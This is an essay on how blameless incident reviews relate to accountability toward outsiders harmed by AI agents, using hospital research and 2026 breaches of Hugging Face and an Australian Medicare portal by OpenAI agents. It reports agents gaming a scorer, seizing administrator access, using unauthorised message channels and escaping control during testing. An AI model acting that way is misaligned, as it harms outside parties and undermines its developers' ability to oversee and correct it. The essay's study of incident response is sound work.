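# Blameless Incident Reviews and Accountability to People Harmed by AI Agents

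## What a blameless review is and why it may conflict with what victims are owed

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent harms an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that neither developed the agent nor runs it, the company behind the agent has to learn what went wrong and answer to the outsider. Software companies commonly learn from failures by writing a blameless postmortem, an internal analysis that looks for causes in systems and working conditions. The company does not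 punish staff for honest mistakes they report. Accountability to the outsider can include an explanation, an apology, money and proof that something has changed.

These two tasks may conflict. An engineer who speaks freely in a review helps create a candid record of the company's failings, which a lawyer for the person harmed would want to read. Hospitals have faced the same problem for decades, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

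### What a postmortem contains

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident. The record covers the impact, what staff did to contain the problem, the root causes, and the follow-up actions to prevent a repeat. Google's teams decide in advance what will trigger a postmortem. Typical triggers are any data loss, downtime visible to users, and a failure of the monitoring that should have caught the problem.

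The practice has spread beyond technology companies. Under the British Ministry of Justice's *Blameless Post-Incident Review Process*, the person leading the response has 72 hours from the end of an incident to schedule a meeting. That person drafts a summary of what happened and whom it affected, and builds a timeline from detection to resolution. At the meeting, participants sort the causes into technical failures, gaps in procedure, and human decisions, and give every recommendation an owner and a deadline. AI companies' public reports can follow a similar structure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts the events, analyzes their causes, and describes planned work on security and monitoring.

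Google gives an example in a later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*. Staff were retiring a single rack of servers, a routine job. The automation wiped the rack's disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. The list of machines to wipe was now empty because the disks had already been wiped, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Users saw a slight slowdown. Reinstalling the machines took two days, and adding safety checks took several weeks. When a similar failure occurred three years later, those checks kept it much smaller.

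The chapter compares two write-ups of this incident. The bad one, which appeared four months late, holds a named engineer solely responsible and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good one, which staff circulated within a week, concentrates on the gaps in the design and gives each action an owner, a priority and a verifiable end state. The incident shows the practical case for blamelessness, because disciplining whoever ran the job a second time would not have fixed the bug.

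### Where the blameless form came from

Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill people. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, a landmark report that showed how common medical error was. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident* recounts how that report and several scandals, including one at Bundaberg Hospital in Australia, drew attention to the need for safer care. Hospitals and governments then started programmes for telling patients about errors, and legislatures passed laws on apologies. The hospital safety movement therefore dealt with injured people as well as with learning from errors, but software engineers borrowed mostly the methods for learning.

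Software companies borrowed the blameless review largely through the work of safety researchers. In 2012 John Allspaw, once chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, described the company's approach on its engineering blog. He later republished the post on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He used the researcher Sidney Dekker's phrase "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that an organisation gets rid of error by getting rid of the people who err. Allspaw objected that engineers only take actions that make sense to them at the time, so a reviewer has to find out why an action made sense. He called this looking for the "second story". In the first story human error causes the failure, and in the second the error is itself an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation.

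Etsy (2016) later published a guide for people who run these meetings, and introduced it with a case adapted from real notes. An engineer who had caused a nine-minute outage apologised to the meeting and said he must not have been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to record the cause as "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to go back through what he had done. Before releasing his change, he had checked the page of test results and read that zero tests had failed, when the page showed eight failures. The page used a small italic font with slashes through its zeros, and when he put it on the big screen, most of the room, including the facilitator, misread it too. His apology was sincere, but if the meeting had ended there, the next engineer would have had to rely on the same hard-to-read page.

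### What blamelessness promises, and to whom

Allspaw promises engineers that they can give a detailed account of what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. *How to run a blameless postmortem*, from the workplace software company Atlassian, describes this as freedom from shaming and firing. One Atlassian engineer took down the entire company for 45 minutes with a syntax mistake in a configuration file. Atlassian estimates that the outage cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The engineer kept the job, and the company added an automatic check on the file.

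The promise is narrower than the word "blameless" suggests. Atlassian accepts that a review may identify who made the mistake. Allspaw denies that engineers get "off the hook", because he expects them to help repair the system and teach colleagues how to avoid the same error. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Many organisations also pair blameless reviews with a just culture, a policy that protects honest error but still punishes recklessness.

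All of this is accountability to colleagues and employers. A company can promise not to punish its staff, but it cannot promise them that a court will refuse to hear a claim or that a regulator will stay away. Blamelessness, as these companies describe it, also entitles outsiders to nothing. Google comes closest to considering them. It suggests sharing postmortems widely, "perhaps even with your customers", and notes that the people affected by an outage are waiting for an explanation. But this is advice about restoring trust, and it gives customers no right to the postmortem or to payment. Google also keeps anything that might identify a user out of its postmortems, so people harmed by an incident can appear in them only anonymously.

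Atlassian mentions critics who worry that blameless reviews do not foster accountability, and replies that people admit mistakes more readily when they don't fear the consequences. That may well be true of employees, but it does not help someone outside the company who never hears what they admitted.

The benefits of blameless reviews are also less certain than their advocates suggest. Google credits them with fewer outages, and Atlassian is similarly confident, but each company is describing its own success, and neither compares its results with those of organisations that do things differently. Their examples are also mild. The outsiders in Google's case study experienced only a slight slowdown, and habits formed on such incidents may not carry over to one with a victim.

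### What a harmed outsider may want

It helps to separate four things:

- *Explanation*: an account of what happened and why.
- *Acknowledgement*: an admission that the harm occurred and, where it is true, that the organisation was responsible for it.
- *Repair*: money, or work that puts the damage right.
- *Evidence of change*: some sign that the same thing will not happen to the next person.

An organisation can supply any of these without the others. It can pay and admit nothing, for instance, or apologise and change nothing.

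Research with patients supports the distinctions. A systematic review, *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, found that patients expected staff to acknowledge what had happened and take responsibility. They responded well to an apology only if it seemed sincere. For some, even a sincere apology was not enough, and they wanted to know what steps the hospital had taken. Some patients also saw taking responsibility as a precondition for learning. Allspaw takes almost the opposite view, that people will reveal what an organisation needs to learn only once it stops looking for someone to blame. The two views are compatible if the organisation can take responsibility without punishing the individual.

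*The struggle against perceived negligence*, a study of patients harmed in Norwegian hospitals, found that few had received an apology or a detailed explanation. Two had received both, but found them noncommittal because the staff had not invited them to share their own experiences. *Patient safety culture through the lenses of surgical patients* describes people who had to prove for themselves what had happened to them and found it hard to move on without concrete information. Both studies are based on interviews with people whose care went badly, so they are good evidence of what such people can want but much weaker evidence of how many want each thing.

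*Review of Medical Malpractice Issues in Malaysia under Tort Litigation System* cites a survey in which money came fourth among the reasons for wanting to sue, behind disclosure, an apology and the prevention of future errors. The exact order does not deserve much weight, because the review cites the survey secondhand, from an article by an American surgeons' association, and people may prefer not to name money as their motive.

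Companies and governments seem to want similar things. Delangue was asking for an explanation when he requested the agents' records, and for a kind of repair when he requested computing power. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that after an OpenAI agent breached a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament and listed new safeguards.

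### How a negligence claim runs

An outsider who gets none of these things can go to court. For accidental harm, the usual ground is negligence. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care expected of a reasonable person or organisation, and that this caused a real loss. Procedures differ between countries, and the one described here is roughly the American one.

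The claim begins when the claimant files a complaint, a court document that sets out what the defendant did and what the claimant wants, which need not be money. A September 2026 complaint over the Hugging Face break-in argued that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and asked the court to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit meritless. Once a complaint is filed, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true.

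If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to hand over documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses to testify under oath. In a case about an AI agent, the documents might include emails, risk assessments and the agent's execution traces (the stored record of what it did). A party can withhold privileged material, such as confidential communications with its lawyers to get legal advice. A postmortem is an obvious document to request because its writers tried to be frank, listed the causes and often shared it across the company.

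Most claims that get this far settle before trial. The defendant pays an agreed sum and the claimant drops the claim, typically with no admission of fault and often with a promise to keep the terms private. If the two sides cannot agree, a judge or jury decides whether negligence is more likely than not and, if so, how much the defendant must pay. Going to trial can take years and cost a lot, which deters even established companies. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, read Delangue's public remarks as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to take on a leading AI company in court.

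A successful claim brings repair, but it brings explanation, acknowledgement or change only incidentally. Discovery may turn up an explanation, though the lawyers see it first and the claimant may not be free to repeat it. A settlement usually avoids acknowledgement, and an award of damages does not by itself require anyone to change how they work. The Malaysian review quotes the English judge Lord Woolf, who wrote in his 1996 report on civil justice that besides compensation, patients need an explanation, an apology or accountability, and assurance against a repeat, and that the law of negligence does not cater for those needs.

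### The argument for conflict

The case that an organisation cannot both learn blamelessly and answer to outsiders rests on four premises.

1. An outsider can get compensation only if someone finds a particular person at fault.
2. Telling outsiders what went wrong, and apologising to them, brings claims that they would not otherwise make.
3. Those claims put the internal review before a court.
4. Staff who expect this say less in reviews, so the organisation learns less.

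The conclusion is that an organisation that answers to outsiders gives up blameless learning.

The premises form two arguments. Under premise 1, paying an outsider means singling out an employee, so the company cannot pay without breaking its promise to staff. Premises 2 to 4 describe a slower process, in which openness leads to lawsuits, lawsuits expose the review, and exposure silences the people whose accounts the review depends on. Anyone who thinks an organisation can keep its reviews blameless and give victims what they are owed must reject premise 1, but only one of premises 2 to 4. Even that may be unnecessary, because those three premises are matters of degree and could all hold while doing little damage.

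Premise 1 is a universal claim about how compensation works, so a single working counterexample would refute it. The counterexample could be a rule that makes an organisation pay for harm caused by the way it arranged its work, even if no employee was at fault, or a no-fault compensation scheme that pays for injuries without proof of negligence. There is reason to expect that such arrangements exist. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that most harm in healthcare comes from teams running into system failures, not from one professional's actions. If the premise were true, most harmed patients could recover no compensation.

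AI agents make it harder to determine who is at fault. Three months after the Medicare breach, the Australian government had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk helping the company build its defence. A review that blames no employee could have the same effect if it blames the software instead.

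Premise 2 is a prediction about what people do, and the Malaysian review gives reasons both to believe it and to doubt it. Doctors and hospitals fear that a claimant's lawyer will use an apology as an admission of negligence. Yet patients who are given information willingly, and who believe that the hospital has improved, may see no need to sue. Both effects could be real, because disclosure can calm people who already know that something went wrong and can also alert people who would never have found out. Surveys of why people sue cannot show which effect is larger, but claims data could. A study would compare the number and cost of claims before and after a hospital begins to disclose, preferably alongside hospitals that did not, because claims may be rising or falling everywhere. A drop, or no change, would count against the premise.

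The evidence that bears on premise 3 is legal. The premise would be false wherever statutes or court rulings reliably keep internal reviews out of claimants' hands. But the outsider also wants the review, which may be the best explanation anyone has, and those laws would withhold it. A better refutation would show that outsiders get the facts of what happened while the staff's candid discussion stays private.

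Premise 4 relies on a mechanism that Allspaw described at Etsy. When managers punish an engineer, other engineers stop trusting them and withhold details, so managers know less about how the work is really done and errors become more likely. The premise extends this account from employers to courts and claimants, but engineers might fear a lawsuit against their company much less than losing their jobs. People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to either threat. Benjamin and Gallagher think that human nature strongly resists sharing information when something has gone wrong, and that people stay quiet and hope the trouble will pass. To test the premise, researchers therefore need to compare reporting before and after a change in legal exposure, or between places where exposure differs. If reports held steady while exposure rose, that would count against the premise. Researchers also need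 a separate measure of how much harm occurred, because a fall in reports may mean more silence or fewer accidents.

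## What outsiders harmed by AI agents asked for and received in 2026

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Its staff detected the agents in mid-July, shut them out and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The company did not yet know whose system it was. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in on their behalf. It also apologised to them for any disruption, and was the first organisation to apologise for the attack.

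### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face's post appeared. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity.

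OpenAI's August technical report suggests that both versions are partly true. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had touched its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged strange behaviour inside OpenAI's research network. Staff did not connect this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating the same attack.

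OpenAI found the agents through its alert, and Hugging Face's records helped to show whom they had attacked. A company cannot explain or apologise for something it has not noticed, so a victim may have to notice it instead. Hugging Face was able to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, using an AI model on its own machines, but a smaller organisation might never have known it had been attacked.

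### What Hugging Face asked for

Delangue published his two requests on 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives. Constantin reports that he wanted OpenAI to release the traces to the whole research community, and that he wanted computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. He did not ask for cash, and neither request was compensation in the usual sense, because neither depended on what the attack had cost his company.

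A court hearing a negligence claim would probably not have ordered either one. Damages compensate for a loss, and by OpenAI's account the agents took a limited amount of internal data, some credentials and four private code repositories. Delangue therefore had a reason not to sue besides his company's size, which was the reason Novak suspected.

In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a 2 August interview, Delangue said he wanted the traces because they would include what the engineers had asked the agents to do and would show whether the mistake was a human error, a system fault or an AI error. He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which its owner trusts to run without checking every stage, and said that engineers sometimes make mistakes. He wanted companies to be accountable for their agents and a rule requiring them to disclose attacks, but he did not ask OpenAI to discipline anyone.

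Those are close to the questions a blameless reviewer would ask. This is only weak evidence against the idea that victims want a culprit, because Delangue runs a software company and the attack injured nobody. He also had commercial interests. Hugging Face hosts openly available models, and he used the same interview to argue for more of them. Free computing power for Hugging Face users would help the company's business as well as the users' security.

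### The explanation OpenAI gave

On 26 August OpenAI published its findings in a 37-page technical report and a shorter blog post, which describe missed warnings fairly openly. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. But the leaders of the response did not see how significant the messages between agents were, and testing resumed on 7 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

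The report identifies these people only by role. It looks for causes in the design of the test environment, the training of the models and the way staff passed on concerns. In that respect it resembles Google's example of a good postmortem. Outsiders can still learn from it that OpenAI's staff had come across the agents' behaviour three times before the attack, and OpenAI published this without exposing any individual. The report cannot show whether staff spoke freely to the investigators, or what they left out. Outside lawyers, assisted by the security firm CrowdStrike, also took part in the response, and this arrangement may affect whether a court could obtain the material behind the report.

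Delangue got only part of what he had asked for. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the prompt, the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. The prompt was the first thing Delangue had said a trace should contain. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about it. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own postmortem of late July, which OpenAI contributed to and which reproduces code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did print extracts from the agents' messages and reasoning in its blog post, but these are a poor substitute for the full record because OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, chose them.

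### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI gave a fuller record to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to supply more transcripts after they noted gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly $400,000.

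In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick the scorer into accepting those answers as honest work. OpenAI's August blog post likewise describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

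The inquiry was narrow, though. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover, and the terms excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's internal investigation and its remediation plans. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face and why, but only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded and what has changed since.

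### Acknowledgement, repair and change

Within a day or so of making the connection, OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible. In its announcement, titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for its help but did not apologize. The announcement ends with a statement from Delangue, who said Hugging Face was grateful for the collaboration. He published his demands four days later.

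OpenAI went further in its August blog post, writing that "this incident should never have occurred" and that its models' behaviour fell well short of what it wanted, but again it did not apologise. In the technical report published the same day, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas in the blog post it wrote that they "should have". The blog post's wording comes close to admitting a failure rather than describing a missed opportunity. How a court may treat such wording depends on the law of apologies and admissions.

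At a security conference in August, OpenAI's staff also stressed that the agents had acted in ways the company "did not intend", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). The lack of intent may reassure the public, but it would not be a defense to a negligence claim. Delangue told Fortune he was not sure why a leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' records.

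As for repair, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and helped the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. This addresses a problem Hugging Face had when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. But the help falls well short of what Delangue requested, and he had instead concluded that defenders need open models they can run themselves. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither of his requests. A month later, in its long account of the incident and its future plans, OpenAI offered Hugging Face no payment or computing power.

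The changes OpenAI promised are more substantial. It paused some training, restricted its test systems' access to the internet and locked away the model mainly responsible. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its research, and reported that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule this specific is more useful to a victim than a general promise to do better because someone could check whether staff follow it, though at present only OpenAI's staff or people with its permission could do so.

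### Owners of other accounts

Hugging Face was the best known of the outsiders but not the only one. By late July OpenAI had found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the agents only read information, and they used the other two to store data and relay traffic. One agent also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that the agent had not compromised its wider platform.

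OpenAI committed to notifying the owners of the affected services directly. The account holders may depend on those services to pass on the news. OpenAI's technical report identifies one service only as "Organization 1". Anonymity may suit the service, but it makes it hard for the service's customers to learn that another customer's account, or perhaps their own, was involved in the attack.

Hugging Face's users are in a similar position. The agents found and shared the login credentials of 14 accounts, and copied some private data from the site into a public collection. The affected users are unlikely to get a meeting with OpenAI's executives, but Hugging Face, which was itself broken into, promised to contact them.

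Some victims may not learn that they were harmed until a developer looks for such cases. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its records and found three unrelated cases of its AI behaving similarly, according to Fortune. Anthropic deserves credit for searching, but it took an accident at a competitor to prompt it. Victims who haven't noticed an intrusion cannot ask for an explanation or file a claim until someone tells them about it.

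### Australia

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, twelve weeks later. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

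The public learned of the breach later still, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The government may have caused part of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays in Canberra.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September, five days after Albanese spoke, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company conceded that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and wrote, "We also should have handled our response better." This is a fuller acknowledgement than Hugging Face received in either of OpenAI's two main posts about the July attack, though the agents did much more damage in that attack.

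One explanation is that OpenAI was apologising partly for its silence. It had less to regret with Hugging Face, which it had contacted within a day of finding the stolen credentials. Another is that a government can regulate OpenAI and summon its executives, and Hugging Face cannot. Both may be true. The public apology came only after the prime minister had made the breach public, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

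OpenAI promised Australia a task force to ward off future attacks, as The Queenslander reports, and support for strengthening the country's cyber defences. It is unclear whether the company also offered any cash compensation. The breach may not have caused a loss that is easy to price, but the agency had to investigate it, which costs money.

OpenAI also wrote that it would "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. That could be useful, because OpenAI knows more than most about how its agents fail. It is also an odd form of accountability, since it gives a company that was slow to disclose a breach a say in how companies should disclose breaches.

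Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament at a committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, drew attention to the absence of Sam Altman, the chief executive. Who delivers an apology can affect how sincere it seems. But unlike a written statement, the hearing allowed members of parliament to ask questions and required OpenAI to answer in public. The Norwegian patients who found their hospitals' explanations noncommittal had complained of having no such exchange.

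Albanese seemed satisfied with OpenAI's conduct by then. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he called the company very constructive and open since the breach came to light. In the same remarks, he said his government also wants the economic benefits of AI. Patients who use Medicare might judge OpenAI's conduct differently.

### The lawsuits

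Others did go to court over the attack. September's public-interest suit seeks an order against further hacking. The order would protect future victims and might give Hugging Face some assurance against a repeat, but it would not compensate for the harm already done.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It names OpenAI's foundation and its company as defendants, along with 100 placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and it does not single out an engineer.

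The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent can escape control in a test without harming anyone outside the company, so this is not a count of victims. The state also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the state, the company answered subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information) with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If both allegations are true, some outsiders may not know that an agent harmed them. A private victim could also have trouble getting records that a state has struggled to obtain, although a judge may yet order OpenAI to produce more.

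The case offers some support for the premise that openness leads to claims. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had described such signs in its August report, which may have made the state's case easier to write. But the state also has its own powers to investigate, and says it sued partly because OpenAI disclosed too little. Hugging Face knew by 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible, and Delangue still preferred to negotiate. The August report cannot explain that choice because he made it before the report came out.

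Little of what California seeks would reach the victims. An injunction would order OpenAI to change its conduct, and abatement would require it to end what the state regards as a public nuisance. Civil penalties go to the government. "Other equitable relief" can include returning money that a business gained unfairly, but Hugging Face's losses are mostly the cost of repairing its systems, and OpenAI did not gain that money. The state argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. Those that have already paid would probably need to bring their own claims or reach an agreement with OpenAI.

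The lawsuits could still give victims an account of what happened if evidence becomes public. A court order would also be a stronger sign of change than a company's promise. The table compares these possibilities with what outsiders had received from OpenAI.

| Case | Explanation | Acknowledgement | Repair | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detailed report and outside investigation; full traces not public when OpenAI reported in August | Responsibility accepted; no apology in OpenAI's July or August posts | Access to OpenAI's models and help with defences; no agreement on the $100 million of computing power by 27 July | Specific new controls, outside the scope of METR's investigation |
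| Owners of other affected accounts and services | Direct notice to the services; account holders may depend on the services for news | Use of the accounts disclosed, in one case without naming the service | No payment in OpenAI's July or August posts | The same controls |
| Australian government | Notice after twelve weeks, then a public account and testimony | Written apology, repeated in parliament | Task force and help with cyber defences; unclear whether any cash | New safeguards described to parliament |
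| September lawsuit, if it succeeds | Possible, through evidence made public | Possible, through a court's findings | None from the order to stop hacking | Court order against further hacking |
| California's lawsuit, if it succeeds | Possible, through evidence made public | Possible, through a court's findings | Penalties go to the government | Court-ordered changes |

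## Holding an organisation responsible without blaming its staff

California's lawsuit could succeed without a finding that any one employee did wrong, but it mainly seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation. Under Premise 1, compensation requires a culprit. Whether that is true depends on the kind of claim the outsider brings.

### What a claimant has to prove

Punishing an individual requires identifying a culprit, whether an employer is dismissing an engineer, a licensing board is striking off a doctor, or a state is prosecuting either of them. A criminal court usually also needs proof of intent, recklessness or gross carelessness. The victim tends to get little from these punishments, since fines go to the state and a dismissal brings no compensation.

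Most compensation for negligence comes from employers. In many legal systems, a company must pay for harm that its staff cause by carelessness at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. The claimant has to prove that someone on the staff was negligent, but may not have to identify the person. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man went into hospital to have two stiff fingers treated and left with four stiff fingers. The English Court of Appeal held the hospital liable, although he could not say which of the people treating him had been careless. An employer that has paid compensation can sometimes recover the money from the employee. Few employers try to, and a company that runs blameless reviews could promise its staff that it won't.

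Often there is no single culprit. *Resolution After Medical Injuries* (Schulz, 2025) describes Aviva, a 14-year-old American who went to hospital with a severe allergic reaction. The children's department was full, so staff put her with the adults. She then received 3 milligrams of adrenaline instead of the 0.3 a nurse had ordered, and it went into a vein instead of a muscle. She nearly died. A claimant in such a case can also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it had no check that would have caught a tenfold overdose. Similarly, a claimant could argue that an AI developer was negligent because it ran powerful agents without adequate monitoring. Such a claim concerns how the organisation arranged its work, and it can succeed even if every employee behaved reasonably.

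Product liability depends even less on personal fault. The claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In strict product liability, the manufacturer then has to pay however careful its staff were. Under a no-fault scheme, the claimant only has to prove that the injury is of a kind the scheme covers, not that a product was defective.

| Route | What someone must prove | Must anyone identify a culprit? | Who pays the victim |
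|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing an individual | A particular person broke a rule or a law, usually with some degree of fault | Yes | Usually nobody |
| Employer's liability for its staff | Someone on the staff was negligent at work and caused the loss | Not always, but someone must have been at fault | The employer |
| Organisation's own negligence | The organisation arranged its work carelessly and caused the loss | No | The organisation |
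| Defective product | Defect, damage, and a causal link between them | No | Usually the manufacturer |
| No-fault payment | The injury meets the scheme's test | No | The scheme |

Premise 1 is therefore false as a statement about the law, though it is partly accurate about what staff go through. Lawyers in a vicarious liability case may spend days on one employee's decisions, and knowing that the company will pay may not comfort the employee much. The company also has to decide for itself whether to discipline anyone.

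### When a company should discipline someone

Many hospitals and airlines make that decision with a just-culture test. The British psychologist James Reason set out the best-known version in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). A manager asks whether the person intended the action and the harm, whether they were ill or under the influence of drugs, and whether they knowingly broke a rule and that rule was workable. The manager then applies the substitution test by asking whether a well-motivated colleague with similar skills could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the error.

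David Marx, an American safety engineer, classified staff conduct. The version hospitals commonly use has three categories. *Human error* is an unintended slip or lapse. *At-risk* conduct is a choice, such as a shortcut everyone takes, whose danger the person does not recognise or wrongly believes is justified. *Reckless* conduct is a conscious decision to ignore a serious and unjustifiable risk. Marx advises consoling staff for human error, coaching them for at-risk conduct and disciplining them for reckless conduct. The severity of the outcome should not affect the classification.

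Suppose an engineer sets up a test for an AI agent. The agent needs to download some software, so she opens its access to the internet, and the access is still open when the test begins. The agent uses it to break into another company. There are at least three versions of this story:

- She meant to close the connection, but she changed the setting on the wrong one of two similarly named test systems. This is human error. The company should support her and change the names, or make such connections close automatically.
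- She left it open because closing it tends to break the tests, and her whole team does the same. This is at-risk conduct. The company should coach the team and find out why the safe method is so inconvenient.
- She saw an alert that the agent was probing outside systems, understood it, and switched the alert off to meet a deadline. This is reckless, and discipline is reasonable.

To apply the substitution test, a manager could give several of the engineer's colleagues the same screens and the same deadline, without telling them what happened next. If most of them also leave the connection open, the engineer passes, because she followed the company's normal way of working. But the result also suggests that this way of working was unsafe, and the test does not excuse the company for that.

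The company that the agent broke into suffers the same losses in all three versions. Its claim may succeed even in the first, because an honest mistake can still be negligent. So the developer can decide that its engineer deserves no punishment and still owe the company money.

These tests are less objective than they look. The person who decides whether a risk was "unjustifiable" usually works for the organisation whose deadlines helped to create the risk. A manager can also apply the tests to junior staff and never to the executive who cut the monitoring budget, though Reason's and Marx's questions are not limited to junior staff.

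### Dekker's restorative version

Sidney Dekker, whose work influenced Etsy's reviews, thinks sorting conduct in this way is a mistake. *Restorative Just Culture*, a 2019 study by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, including Dekker, calls Reason and Marx's approach "retributive" because it matches consequences to culpability. The study argues that this approach discourages people from reporting bad news and never settles who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. It also argues that whether staff find the outcome fair depends partly on their place in the hierarchy.

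In the restorative alternative, an organisation starts by asking who is hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. After the break-in, the engineer's company would list the other company, that company's customers and probably the engineer herself as those hurt. The other company might need a full account of what the agent touched and the money to rebuild its systems. The developer's security team would owe the account, and its finance department would owe the money. The engineer may owe an honest account of what she did, but she does not owe the money.

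This suits outsiders better than a just-culture test does, because its first question includes them. A just-culture test can end with a fair decision about the engineer and no contact with the victim. A lawsuit can also end without that contact. Aviva received compensation but never an apology or an explanation from the hospital, and she told Schulz that she would still like to meet the staff. She believed the nurse had wanted to apologise, and she wondered whether the nurse had ever forgiven herself.

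Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the National Health Service around Liverpool, adopted the restorative approach in 2016. It replaced many investigations of staff with conversations among the people involved in an incident, and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. It also removed judgmental language from its policies. Kaur and colleagues then compared the trust's records from before and after:

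- Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operating units fell from 66 to 37.
- Reports of adverse events rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017.
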